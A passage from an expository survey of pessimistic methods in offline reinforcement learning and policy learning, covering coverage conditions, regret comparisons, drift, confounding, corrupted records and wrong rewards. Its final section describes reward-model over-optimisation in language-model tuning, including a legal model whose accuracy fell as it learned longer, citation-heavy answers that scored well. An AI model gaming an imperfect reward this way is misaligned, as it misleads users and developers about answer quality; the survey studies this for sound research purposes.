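V̂(π) − κ m(π).

The rule maximises the lower bound when κ = 1, the estimate when κ = 0, and an upper bound when κ = −1. Researchers call this last case optimism.

Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that the search picks. The true return of π* is at most V̂(π*) + m(π*), and the true return of π̂ is at least V̂(π̂) − m(π̂). Since π̂ has the highest score, V̂(π*) exceeds V̂(π̂) by at most κ[m(π*) − m(π̂)]. Together these give

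V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 + κ) m(π*) + (1 − κ) m(π̂).

When we maximise the lower bound, the second term vanishes and the loss is at most 2m(π*). A useful guarantee then requires a small margin only for the best policy, a condition that Jiang and Xie call *single-policy coverage*. When we maximise the plain estimate, the loss can be as large as m(π*) + m(π̂). Because π̂ is not known in advance and the search tends to pick a policy with a large error, a guarantee has to assume *all-policy coverage*, which is a small margin for every policy.

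The proof also works if π* is any other policy. So even if the records barely cover the best policy, the policy that maximises the lower bound does nearly as well as any policy the records cover well.

Suppose an engine has shown advertisement A to 10,000 visitors and twenty other advertisements to ten visitors each. The true click rates are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for the rest. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the twenty gets seven or more clicks, so the highest estimate almost always belongs to a worse advertisement. With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound at δ = 0.05, the lower bound for A is about 0.58. Even an advertisement with ten clicks from ten visitors would have a lower bound of 0.45, so maximising the lower bound selects A.

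In long tasks, all-policy coverage may be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task in which every sequence of choices leads to a different end. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, so any behaviour policy follows some of them less than once in a million trajectories, although covering one good sequence is much easier.

### How quickly the loss shrinks

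*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the argument to tasks with H steps. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the action values, subtracts a margin from each one and picks the action with the highest result. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would follow. This bound does not depend on how often the data contain other states and actions, and the new policy need not resemble the behaviour policy.

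Suppose rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, and the data cover the best policy's path. With K trajectories of H steps each, the policy chosen by maximising the lower bound then falls short of the best policy by at most order d^1.5 H²/√K, apart from logarithms. Every algorithm must lose a comparable amount on some task and data set. The two bounds differ by a factor of about dH, so the method is close to the best possible but may not reach it.

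In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) expressed coverage as a single number, C*. It is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy divided by how often it appears in the data. C* is 1 if the behaviour policy is already the best one, and 10 if it takes the best action a tenth of the time. The table gives their rates for N records and S situations or states, leaving out constants and logarithms.

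| Task | Loss from maximising the lower bound | Smallest loss any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One situation, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One situation, C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| One decision, two or more situations | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Many steps, C* well above 1 | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

In the third row, the loss shrinks like 1/N when the data come from a nearly perfect policy and like 1/√N otherwise. The algorithm achieves both rates without taking C* as an input. For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm is optimal for every C*.

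The second row is an exception. If C* is below 2, the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time, so the most frequent action in the records is probably the best one. For example, if it takes the best action 80% of the time, the chance that another action is more frequent after 100 records is below one in a billion. Copying the most frequent action is then better than comparing lower bounds, but the user has to know that C* is below 2.

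*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) studies one-step decisions with large classes of policies. It combines the doubly robust estimate with a penalty based on the estimate's estimated variance and the complexity of the class. "Overlap" is the statistical term for coverage. With T records, the loss shrinks like 1/√T if the behaviour policy always gives the best policy's action at least some fixed probability. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

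The result also covers data from systems that learn as they run. Such systems gradually stop trying actions that look bad, which breaks any guarantee that depends on the smallest action probability. Here the probabilities of inferior actions may fall at any rate. If the probabilities of the best policy's actions also fall, but no faster than a power of time, the loss still shrinks, though more slowly. The method requires knowing the probabilities with which the system chose its actions. The researchers report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real data sets.

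### The worst case does not favour pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that these results depend on how one defines optimal. They studied a choice among k actions in a single situation, with a fixed number of records of each action. They measured *regret*, the average shortfall from the best action's reward.

The coefficients 1 + κ and 1 − κ in the inequality above add up to 2, so for any κ between −1 and 1 the loss is at most twice the largest margin, which belongs to the action with the fewest records. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller loss, apart from logarithmic factors, because the best action may be the one with the fewest records. Pessimism, optimism and the plain estimate are therefore equally good in this worst case.

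The three rules behave very differently on particular problems. In the example of the 21 advertisements, suppose that the twenty rare ones have a true click rate of 0.80. The cautious rule still picks A and loses 0.20 clicks per visitor, while maximising the plain estimate almost certainly picks one of the better advertisements. Pessimism does well if the data contain many records of some good action, whereas optimism does well if they contain enough records of every action worse than some good one to rule all those worse actions out.

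The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues considered problems in which a random subset of the actions has unlimited records and the others have one record each. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, pessimism has the smaller regret bound in at least 251 of the 252 possible subsets. With two actions, the guaranteed proportion falls to one half. Simulations that measured actual regret showed the same pattern, and pessimism had lower regret on nearly all problems with many actions. But real behaviour policies do not choose at random which actions to record, so these proportions are not probabilities that pessimism will do better in practice. If every action has the same number of records, the three rules make the same choice.

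They also proved that no rule can be close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its regret is many times that of some other rule that is also good in the worst case, and the ratio grows without limit as records accumulate. But both regrets are negligible in the problems used in the proof, which have two actions whose average rewards differ by at least half of the possible range. With 100 records of each action, choosing the one with the higher observed average picks the worse one less than once in a trillion times.

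Pessimism does outperform optimism and the plain estimate if the regret on each problem is weighted. Xiao and colleagues divided the regret by the error in estimating the best action's reward when someone has revealed which action is best. This error is small if the best action has many records. On every problem, the regret of pessimism is at most a constant times √(log n) times this error, where n is the total number of records. The regret of optimism or the plain estimate can be an arbitrarily large multiple of the error. The weighting heavily penalises missing a good action that has plenty of data, and lightly penalises missing one that has hardly any. It describes what pessimism is good at but does not prove that users should want it. The case for pessimism is strongest when the behaviour policy was competent, because the records then contain many good actions.

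### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

The critique is based on regret, but a lower bound concerns return. Without uncertainty, the policy that maximises return also minimises regret. Jiang and Xie point out that the two objectives can lead to different choices when a method guards against the worst case. Suppose the data place A's click rate between 0.45 and 0.55 and B's between 0.40 and 0.80.

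| Choice | Lowest possible click rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| B for 70% of visitors, A for the rest | 0.415 | 0.105 |

Maximising the lowest possible return selects A. But A could be 0.35 worse than B, whereas B can be at most 0.15 worse than A, so someone who wants to limit regret would prefer B. Randomising between the two reduces the largest regret further, because the policy then chooses the better option some of the time.

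A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, as the tests of safe improvement do. If the current policy always shows A, switching to B could lower performance by 0.15, so this option keeps A. Jiang and Xie argue that researchers should judge an algorithm by the measure it optimises. A hospital that must avoid poor outcomes may care about the lowest return, while a firm choosing between two acceptable advertisements may care more about the return it would lose by not choosing the better one.

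### Optimisation with a million actions

These comparisons all assume that the search finds the policy with the highest score. Aouali argues that with very many actions, finding that policy is harder than estimating the return well. On data sets with up to a million actions, objectives that were easy to optimise consistently produced better policies than sophisticated estimates of the return.

The successful objectives were policy-weighted log-likelihoods, which use the logarithms of the probabilities that the new policy gives to the recorded actions. Suppose a behaviour policy recommended a good film to 1% of visitors, and the search has reached a softmax policy that recommends it to one in a million. Raising the film's score by 0.1 increases its importance weight from 0.0001 to 0.00011, which barely changes the estimated return, but it raises the logarithm of the film's probability by 0.1.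 A search that takes small steps can therefore stall when maximising the estimated return and make progress when maximising the weighted log-likelihood. If the scores are linear in the parameters and no record has a negative weight, every local optimum of the weighted log-likelihood is also a global optimum.

This fits the results of London and Sandler, whose logarithmic objective helped with a hundred classes but not with ten.

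Aouali's finding weakens the assumption that a tighter bound leads to a better policy. It is weaker evidence against caution, because a log-likelihood objective itself tends to keep the policy near the data. The objective falls without limit as the policy's probability for any positively weighted record approaches zero. But it doesn't estimate the return, so a user who wants to know whether the new policy is safe still needs a separate test.

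Optimisation difficulties also limit the use of pessimism in long tasks. One method with a strong guarantee finds, for each policy, the lowest return that any value function consistent with the data would give it. This requires a minimisation inside a maximisation, which Jiang and Xie say is difficult to tune with neural networks. Practical versions use standard step-by-step updates instead, which break the guarantee. Pessimistic value iteration is easier to run, but it needs a reliable margin for every state and action. A common shortcut calculates the margin from the network's last layer, which also invalidates the proof.

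### How strong should the penalty be?

The penalties in the theorems are often too large to use. For pessimistic value iteration, the margin of a state–action pair with N records at a given step is about β/√N, where

β = c · dH √(ln(2dHK/δ))

and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Take a small task with 100 state–action pairs, so that d = 100, and let H = 20, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If c is 1, β is about 9,100. No pair can have more than 10,000 records at one step, so every margin is at least 91. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 20. Every action then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the algorithm cannot tell the policies apart.

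Users therefore choose a weaker penalty. The inequality at the start of the section shows what they give up. With κ = 0.1, the loss is at most

1.1 m(π*) + 0.9 m(π̂),

which again depends on how well the data cover whichever policy the search picks. This guarantee is hardly better than the one for the plain estimate. The actual performance may be much better, because the proved margins are usually far larger than the errors. If every error were less than a tenth of its margin, a penalty of a tenth would still give a valid lower bound, but the user has no proof of that. A penalty that is too strong does not expose the user to badly covered policies, but it raises the limit on the loss to (1 + κ)m(π*).

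*Policy learning "without" overlap* chooses the penalty by cross-validation, adapted to records that arrive in sequence. Cross-validation compares policies on held-out records, and the comparison is least reliable for policies that those records cover badly. For long tasks, Jiang and Xie note that the usual methods for evaluating a policy have settings that also need tuning, so the same problem recurs.

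### The cost of not exploring

Exploration does not help when a policy is chosen only once from fixed data. But if the new policy will collect the next batch of data, maximising the lower bound can make a mistake permanent. Suppose that advertisement A's true click rate is 0.50 and B's is 0.60, but B got only three clicks from its first ten visitors. An engine that always shows the advertisement with the highest lower bound shows A to everyone. It never collects more data on B, and it loses about 100,000 clicks for every million visitors. Choosing the advertisement with the highest estimate has the same result in this case.

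Optimism (κ = −1) avoids the trap because its loss is at most 2m(π̂), so the loss can be large only if the chosen policy's performance is still very uncertain. Using that policy produces new records, which reduce the uncertainty. Under pessimism the loss depends on m(π*), and the engine may never collect the records that would reduce this margin.

In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), Girard, Bibaut and colleagues nevertheless proved that pessimistic updates can learn quickly when each new policy collects the next record. After every visitor, their algorithm estimates each policy's loss relative to the policies that collected the data. It caps the importance weights w, adds a penalty that grows with the average of (w − 1)², and picks the policy with the lowest total. The cap rises slowly so that the bias it causes disappears.

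Their main condition relates performance to coverage. If π is any policy in the class, and d2 is the average squared weight for evaluating the best policy π* on data from π, then

d2 − 1 ≤ C · [V(π*) − V(π)]^β

for some constant C and some β between 0 and 1 (a different β from the one in the penalty). A policy that performs almost as well as the best one must therefore also collect good data about it. Better data lead to a better policy, which in turn collects better data. For policies with a fixed number of parameters and β = 1, the total regret after T visitors grows only like (log T)². With β = ½ it grows roughly like T^⅓, and as β approaches 0 the rate approaches √T.

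Because rewards have a limited range, the condition Girard and colleagues use puts an upper limit on d2 for every policy in the class. It does not require every action to have a minimum probability, but it rules out policies that almost never take an action the best policy relies on. The theorem also limits the complexity of the class in terms of the logarithms of its probabilities, which is a problem if any probability can reach zero. In practice, they suggest using policies that always keep some randomness. The batch method of Haddouche and Sakhi needed a similar condition for its faster rate.

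The regret bound leaves out the loss from this randomness because it compares the algorithm only with the best permitted policy, which must also randomise. In one of their examples, there are two actions and every policy must give each a probability of at least c. With c = 0.05 and click rates of 0.50 and 0.60, even the best permitted policy shows the worse advertisement to 5% of visitors, losing 5,000 clicks per million visitors however long the engine runs. The exploration in this example comes from the minimum probability, and the pessimistic update only determines how to use the resulting data.

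## Which assumptions can fail, and what happens then?

The margin in a lower confidence bound covers sampling error but not false assumptions. If an assumption is false, more data can make the bound converge on the wrong number. Earlier sections described how this happens when coverage is missing, and how the t-test and the bootstrap can be wrong more often than their stated error rate. The assumptions below are harder to check, because the records often look the same whether or not the assumptions hold.

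### Drift

Suppose advertisement B's true click rate fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 while the engine collected its data, and A's stayed at 0.50. With a million records, the lower bound for showing B to everybody is just below 0.60, B's average over the period. But by the end of the period B is no better than A, and it will soon be worse if the trend continues.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the average with a forecast. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weights to estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode, then fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode. To find the margin, SPIN flips the sign of each estimate's deviation from the curve with probability one half and refits the curve, repeating this many times to measure how much the forecast varies. It adopts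 a new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's future performance exceeds an upper bound on the current policy's future performance, because the current policy's performance drifts too.

Forecasting needs more data than averaging. If the curve is a straight line and the estimates are equally noisy, the forecast's margin is twice that of a plain average at the end of the recording period, and about five times that of a plain average one full period later.

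One test used a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The starting policy was nearly optimal at first, and the allowed error rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method made performance worse.

| Speed of drift | Safety test that ignores drift | SPIN | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
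| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test was least safe when the drift was slow, because the margins stayed narrow enough for it to approve policies that were about to get worse. Fast drift makes the estimates noisier, which widens the margins, so the test rarely approves a change. SPIN also improved performance more than the ordinary test did at every drift speed except zero, where its improvement was about three quarters as large.

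SPIN's guarantee holds only in the limit of many episodes, which is consistent with its error rates of slightly over 5%. It also assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's actions don't cause the drift. A sudden change, such as damage to a robot, violates the smoothness assumption. Thomas, one of SPIN's developers, later co-wrote a paper on evaluating policies when actions do affect the drift.

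A policy's return can change quickly even when the environment changes slowly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the transition probabilities from each state change by a total of 0.001 between episodes. Chandak and colleagues' formula then allows a policy's return to change by up to 9.9 per episode, and they show that such a limit can be exact.

### Unknown behaviour probabilities

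Importance weights divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities, so any error in those probabilities carries over to the weights. If the engine showed B with probability 0.10 but a fitted model estimates 0.08, each record of B has a weight of 12.5 instead of 10. The estimated click rate for showing B to everybody then rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Self-normalised weights would cancel this error because it is the same for every visitor, but they can't cancel errors that vary between situations. In a long task the errors multiply, and a weight that is 25% too high at each of 20 steps ends up about 87 times its correct value.

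SPIBB doesn't use importance weights, but it has to copy the behaviour policy's probabilities for rarely recorded actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* substitutes the frequencies in the records. If the original method loses at most ζ with probability at least 1 − δ, the new one loses at most

ζ + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here n is the number of trajectories, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and δ′ is an extra error probability that the user chooses.

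For a task with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra term is 15.7 after 2,000 trajectories, although no return can exceed 20. Reducing it to 1 takes about 490,000 trajectories. Raising SPIBB's threshold doesn't reduce the term. The researchers explain that some such term is unavoidable, because otherwise a user with no data could pretend that an optimal policy had produced the empty dataset and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

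The algorithm performed much better in tests than we would expect from this guarantee. On small random tasks, estimating the probabilities slightly raised average performance but lowered performance in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The harm was clearer on a simulated helicopter, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. With 10,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the behaviour policy in 99% of runs when given the true probabilities and in 97% when a neural network estimated them. With 3,000 steps, these figures fell to 93% and 58%. RaMDP, which penalises rarely recorded actions and needs no behaviour policy, succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs with 3,000 steps, so even a rough estimate was useful.

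### Hidden factors

An estimate can be wrong even when the recorded action frequencies are exact, if something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome. This problem is called *unobserved confounding*. It cannot happen when a computer draws each action using only the recorded situation, but doctors and salespeople often act on things they don't write down.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study in the Women's Health Initiative that found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women on hormone replacement therapy. The parallel randomised trial had to stop the therapy early because the women receiving it had dangerously more heart disease. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy tended to have healthier habits, which the observational data didn't capture.

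The advertising records can hide the same problem. Suppose half the visitors are regular online shoppers, and the engine used who was a shopper to choose ads, but nobody recorded it. The engine showed B to 15% of the shoppers and 5% of the others, which is 10% overall.

| Click rate | Shoppers | Others | True average | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.515 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

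B is worse for both groups, but the records are the same as in the original example, where B appeared better. With 1,000 records, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound for showing B to everyone averages 0.21, which is below the true value of 0.45 only because the margin is so wide. With 10,000 records, the bound averages 0.48 and is too high in about 88% of data sets. With 100,000, it averages 0.56 and is almost always too high.

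Since the records can't reveal the hidden factor, the usual remedy is to assume a limit on its influence and compute the worst case within that limit. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, describe this as a worst-case lower bound on a policy's value. Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a number Γ (gamma). The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability that it isn't taken. Γ = 2 means that the true odds, given everything that influenced the decision, are between half and twice the odds calculated from the records. A record with a calculated weight of w then has a true weight somewhere between

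1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

We find the worst case for B by giving every click the smallest permitted weight and every other record of B the largest, then dividing by the sum of the weights. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) obtains a tighter bound by also requiring the weights to have the correct average, which is 10 for the records of B. The next table shows both worst cases with unlimited data, so it does not include a margin for sampling error.

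| Γ | Possible weights for B | Lowest click rate, Kallus and Zhou | Lowest click rate, Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 8.2 to 12.25 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 7 to 14.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2.2 | 5.1 to 20.8 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The behaviour policy's return of 0.51 was observed directly, so hidden factors don't affect it. Switching to B is therefore safe only if Γ is below about 1.25. In the example, the engine showed B to non-shoppers with odds of 1 to 19, but the odds calculated from the records are 1 to 9, so Γ must be at least 2.1. A user who allowed for that much confounding would keep the behaviour policy.

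No amount of data can show what Γ should be. Kallus and Zhou suggest removing a recorded variable, such as age, and measuring how much the odds change. The user can then judge whether an unrecorded factor might matter as much. If Γ is large enough, their method returns a policy that is no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

Hess and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with different amounts of confounding. The table gives the improvement over a random policy. Both robust methods used the correct Γ, which real users would not know.

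| True Γ | Ordinary importance weights | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Ordinary weights did best when confounding was mild and were almost useless when it was strong. In another test, where the true Γ was 7, the newer method clearly beat a standard doubly robust method even with the newer method's assumed Γ set as high as 100.

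The two robust methods also have different goals. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats worst-case return and worst-case improvement as separate criteria. Kallus and Zhou maximise the worst-case improvement. They compare the new policy and the baseline under the same hidden factor, so an unchanged policy scores exactly zero. As Γ grows, their method returns to the baseline. Hess and colleagues see this return as a weakness, but a hospital that wants to avoid doing harm may prefer it. The bound on improvement that Hess and colleagues use compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so even an unchanged policy can appear to carry a risk of loss.

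### Corrupted records

The bounds rely on every record being correct, but sensors fail and software misreads handwritten medical notes. A single incorrect record with a very large importance weight can affect the result more than hundreds of others.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas measured how far a limited number of false records could raise a safety test's lower bound in the worst case. They argued that a test able to withstand deliberate tampering would also withstand accidental errors. In simulations of a navigation task and diabetes treatment, each with 1,500 genuine records, one false record was enough for a test with self-normalised weights to approve a worse policy. With plain weights, it took false records amounting to about 3% of the data. Plain weights needed more false records because their lower bound started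 much further below the threshold, which doesn't make them more trustworthy.

The Panacea algorithm limits the effect of false records by capping the importance weights. The user states how many records might be false and how large a shift in the bound is tolerable, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these. More suspected false records lead to a lower cap, which also lowers the bound for good policies, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. The guarantee fails if the user underestimates the number of false records.

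### Rare disasters

A policy can be dangerous even when the bound on its expected return is correct. Suppose that an old treatment gives every patient an outcome of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new one gives 95% of patients 0.90 and the other 5% the worst possible outcome, 0. Its average is 0.855, so with enough data it passes any test of safe improvement in expected return. But the average over the worst-off tenth of patients, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), falls from 0.80 to 0.45.

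One way to control such risks is to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. Let F(t) be the probability that a policy's reward is at most t. Importance weighting estimates it as

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{rᵢ ≤ t},

where the last factor is 1 if the recorded reward is at most t and 0 otherwise. Chandak, Thomas and colleagues used distribution estimates of this kind in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) to evaluate policies fixed in advance. If F̂ is within ε of F at every t, many measures of risk are wrong by at most Lε, where L depends on the measure. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average reward and 1/p for the average over the worst fraction p.

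Guarantees about rare outcomes therefore need much more data. With 1,000 records from the target policy itself, ε is 0.043 at 95% confidence. The margin is then 0.043 for the average reward but 0.86, almost the whole scale, for the average over the worst 5%. Reducing the larger margin to 0.043 would take 400,000 records. This conversion works for many risk measures, so it can be looser than an inequality designed for one. Thomas and Learned-Miller published inequalities specifically for CVaR in 2019.

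*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the distribution approach from evaluating policies to choosing them. The method estimates the distribution for each policy, calculates the chosen risk measure from it and subtracts a margin, then picks the policy with the highest result. If the behaviour policy could never have taken the new policy's action in some recorded situation, the method can assume the lowest possible reward there, which keeps the bound finite. The earlier pessimistic method for average rewards, from *Policy learning "without" overlap*, gives such a policy a bound of minus infinity.

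As with the average reward, the behaviour policy has to cover only the best policy, and the shortfall from that policy shrinks at the best possible rate, 1/√n. Wan and colleagues conclude that managing risk is no harder statistically. This refers to the rate, but L still widens the margin for rare outcomes. The theory covers tasks with a single decision, known behaviour probabilities and policies that don't randomise.

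### The wrong reward

A bound applies only to the recorded reward, such as a click or a score from a model trained on human ratings. If people click on advertisement B because it is misleading, more data will increase confidence that B gets clicks, but not that it serves visitors well.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimistic methods can sometimes learn the intended behaviour from data with wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks with five algorithms. For many of these policies, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On several data sets, the policies trained on wrong rewards outperformed both the behaviour policy and direct imitation of the data. A few also outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

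The explanation is that pessimism penalises leaving the data. Suppose that a hopping robot has 1,000 steps to complete and that recording stops if it falls. The algorithm has no data on what follows a fall, so it assumes the lowest possible reward, say −1, for every remaining step. If all the recorded rewards are zero, falling after 200 steps scores −800 and staying upright scores 0. If hopping truly earns 0.5 per step and the sign has been reversed, falling after 200 steps scores −900 and hopping to the end scores −500. In both cases it is better to stay upright. (Li and colleagues deleted the final record of each fall when they used wrong rewards, so the algorithms did not learn that a fall simply ended the episode.)

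Standing still for 1,000 steps would score 0 under the reversed rewards, which is better than hopping would score. The method therefore learns to hop only if the data lack long trajectories of standing still. In one of the hopping data sets, a trajectory's true performance was almost proportional to its length, so the only way to stay upright for long in that data set was to hop well.

Li and colleagues prove the general result for sufficiently pessimistic algorithms. Such an algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward among policies that stay within the data over the long run. If all of those policies are good, the recorded reward hardly matters. This can happen when people stop bad trajectories early, when supervisors intervene before serious failures, or when an expert produced all the data. It can also happen when recordings of failed trajectories end at a time limit, while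 trajectories that reach the goal are treated as staying there forever.

The effect disappeared when the data contained many ways to keep an episode going. With data from a mixture of hopping or walking policies, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than true ones. For a running robot whose trajectories all lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards were mostly no better than imitation. More varied data can therefore hurt when the reward is wrong, even though it can help when the reward is right. The algorithm also mattered, as conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on the walking robot with wrong rewards, while two algorithms proven to be pessimistic were much more robust.

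Pessimism can also make a policy safer without any safety reward. Li and colleagues deleted every record that involved a safety cost and trained the same two algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies performed comparably to the best specialised methods, except on one group of tasks where the other methods also struggled. This works only if someone can recognise the unsafe records and a safe policy can stay within the remaining data.

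A user with a wrong reward can't easily tell whether the data will have this helpful effect. Li and colleagues estimate its strength by training on several wrong rewards and measuring the true performance of the resulting policies, which requires the true reward. They also warn that the data may favour behaviour the user doesn't want, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the intended policy.

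## What do these ideas contribute to training language models and to AI safety?

A language model is a policy whose situation is a prompt and whose action is an answer. Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An earlier version of the model writes pairs of answers, people mark the better answer in each pair, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

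Here the earlier version is the behaviour policy and the tuned model is the target policy. The reward model's training data includes plenty of evidence about answers like the ones people judged and little about others, so a search for the highest score tends to find answers whose scores are too high. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the uncertainty is about whether the scores are right. Developers can easily measure the tuned model's average score, because they can draw as many answers from it as they like.

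### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised against a smaller model while tracking the large model's score, which they called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

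They measured distance from the starting model by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln w over the new policy's answers, where w is an answer's importance weight. Let D be its square root. With *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

D(α − βD),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at D = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with ln D in place of the second D. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) tunes the language model on the human judgements without training a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits methods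 of this kind too.

More recent work asks how far optimisation should go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln m). The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3.

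The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. A curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well, so the experiments mainly rule out faster growth, such as √M. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human judgements or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

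Optimising against an imperfect reward model can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, but this depends on whether the model's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so optimisation does no harm.

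The fall can also begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. If the logged divergence is an average per token (a word or part of a word), as is common in this kind of training, the divergence for a whole answer would be hundreds of times larger. Even so, a low logged divergence did not mean that the model was safe from over-optimisation.

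Developers can collect new judgements on the tuned model's answers and retrain the reward model, much as POIS collects a new batch after each round. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

### What the KL penalty misses

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

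A short calculation shows which distance matters. Let r̂ be the reward model's score, r the true reward, and ε the root-mean-square difference between them on the behaviour policy's answers. Write E_π for an average over the new policy's answers and E_μ for one over the behaviour policy's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_μ[w · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · ε = ε √d2.

The new policy's true reward is therefore at least its average score minus ε√d2. This bound has the same form as the Cantelli bound, with the reward model's error in place of sampling noise. The margin depends on the average squared weight, whereas the KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the weight.

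Suppose the behaviour policy gives one bad answer with probability one in a million, and the new policy gives it with probability 1%. The answer's weight is 10,000, but the logarithm of that weight is only 9.2. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.08, while d2 is about 101. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.4 standard deviations gives about the same KL divergence, but its d2 is 1.17. The KL penalty is about the same for both changes, although the first multiplies the possible effect of reward errors by ten and the second hardly increases it.

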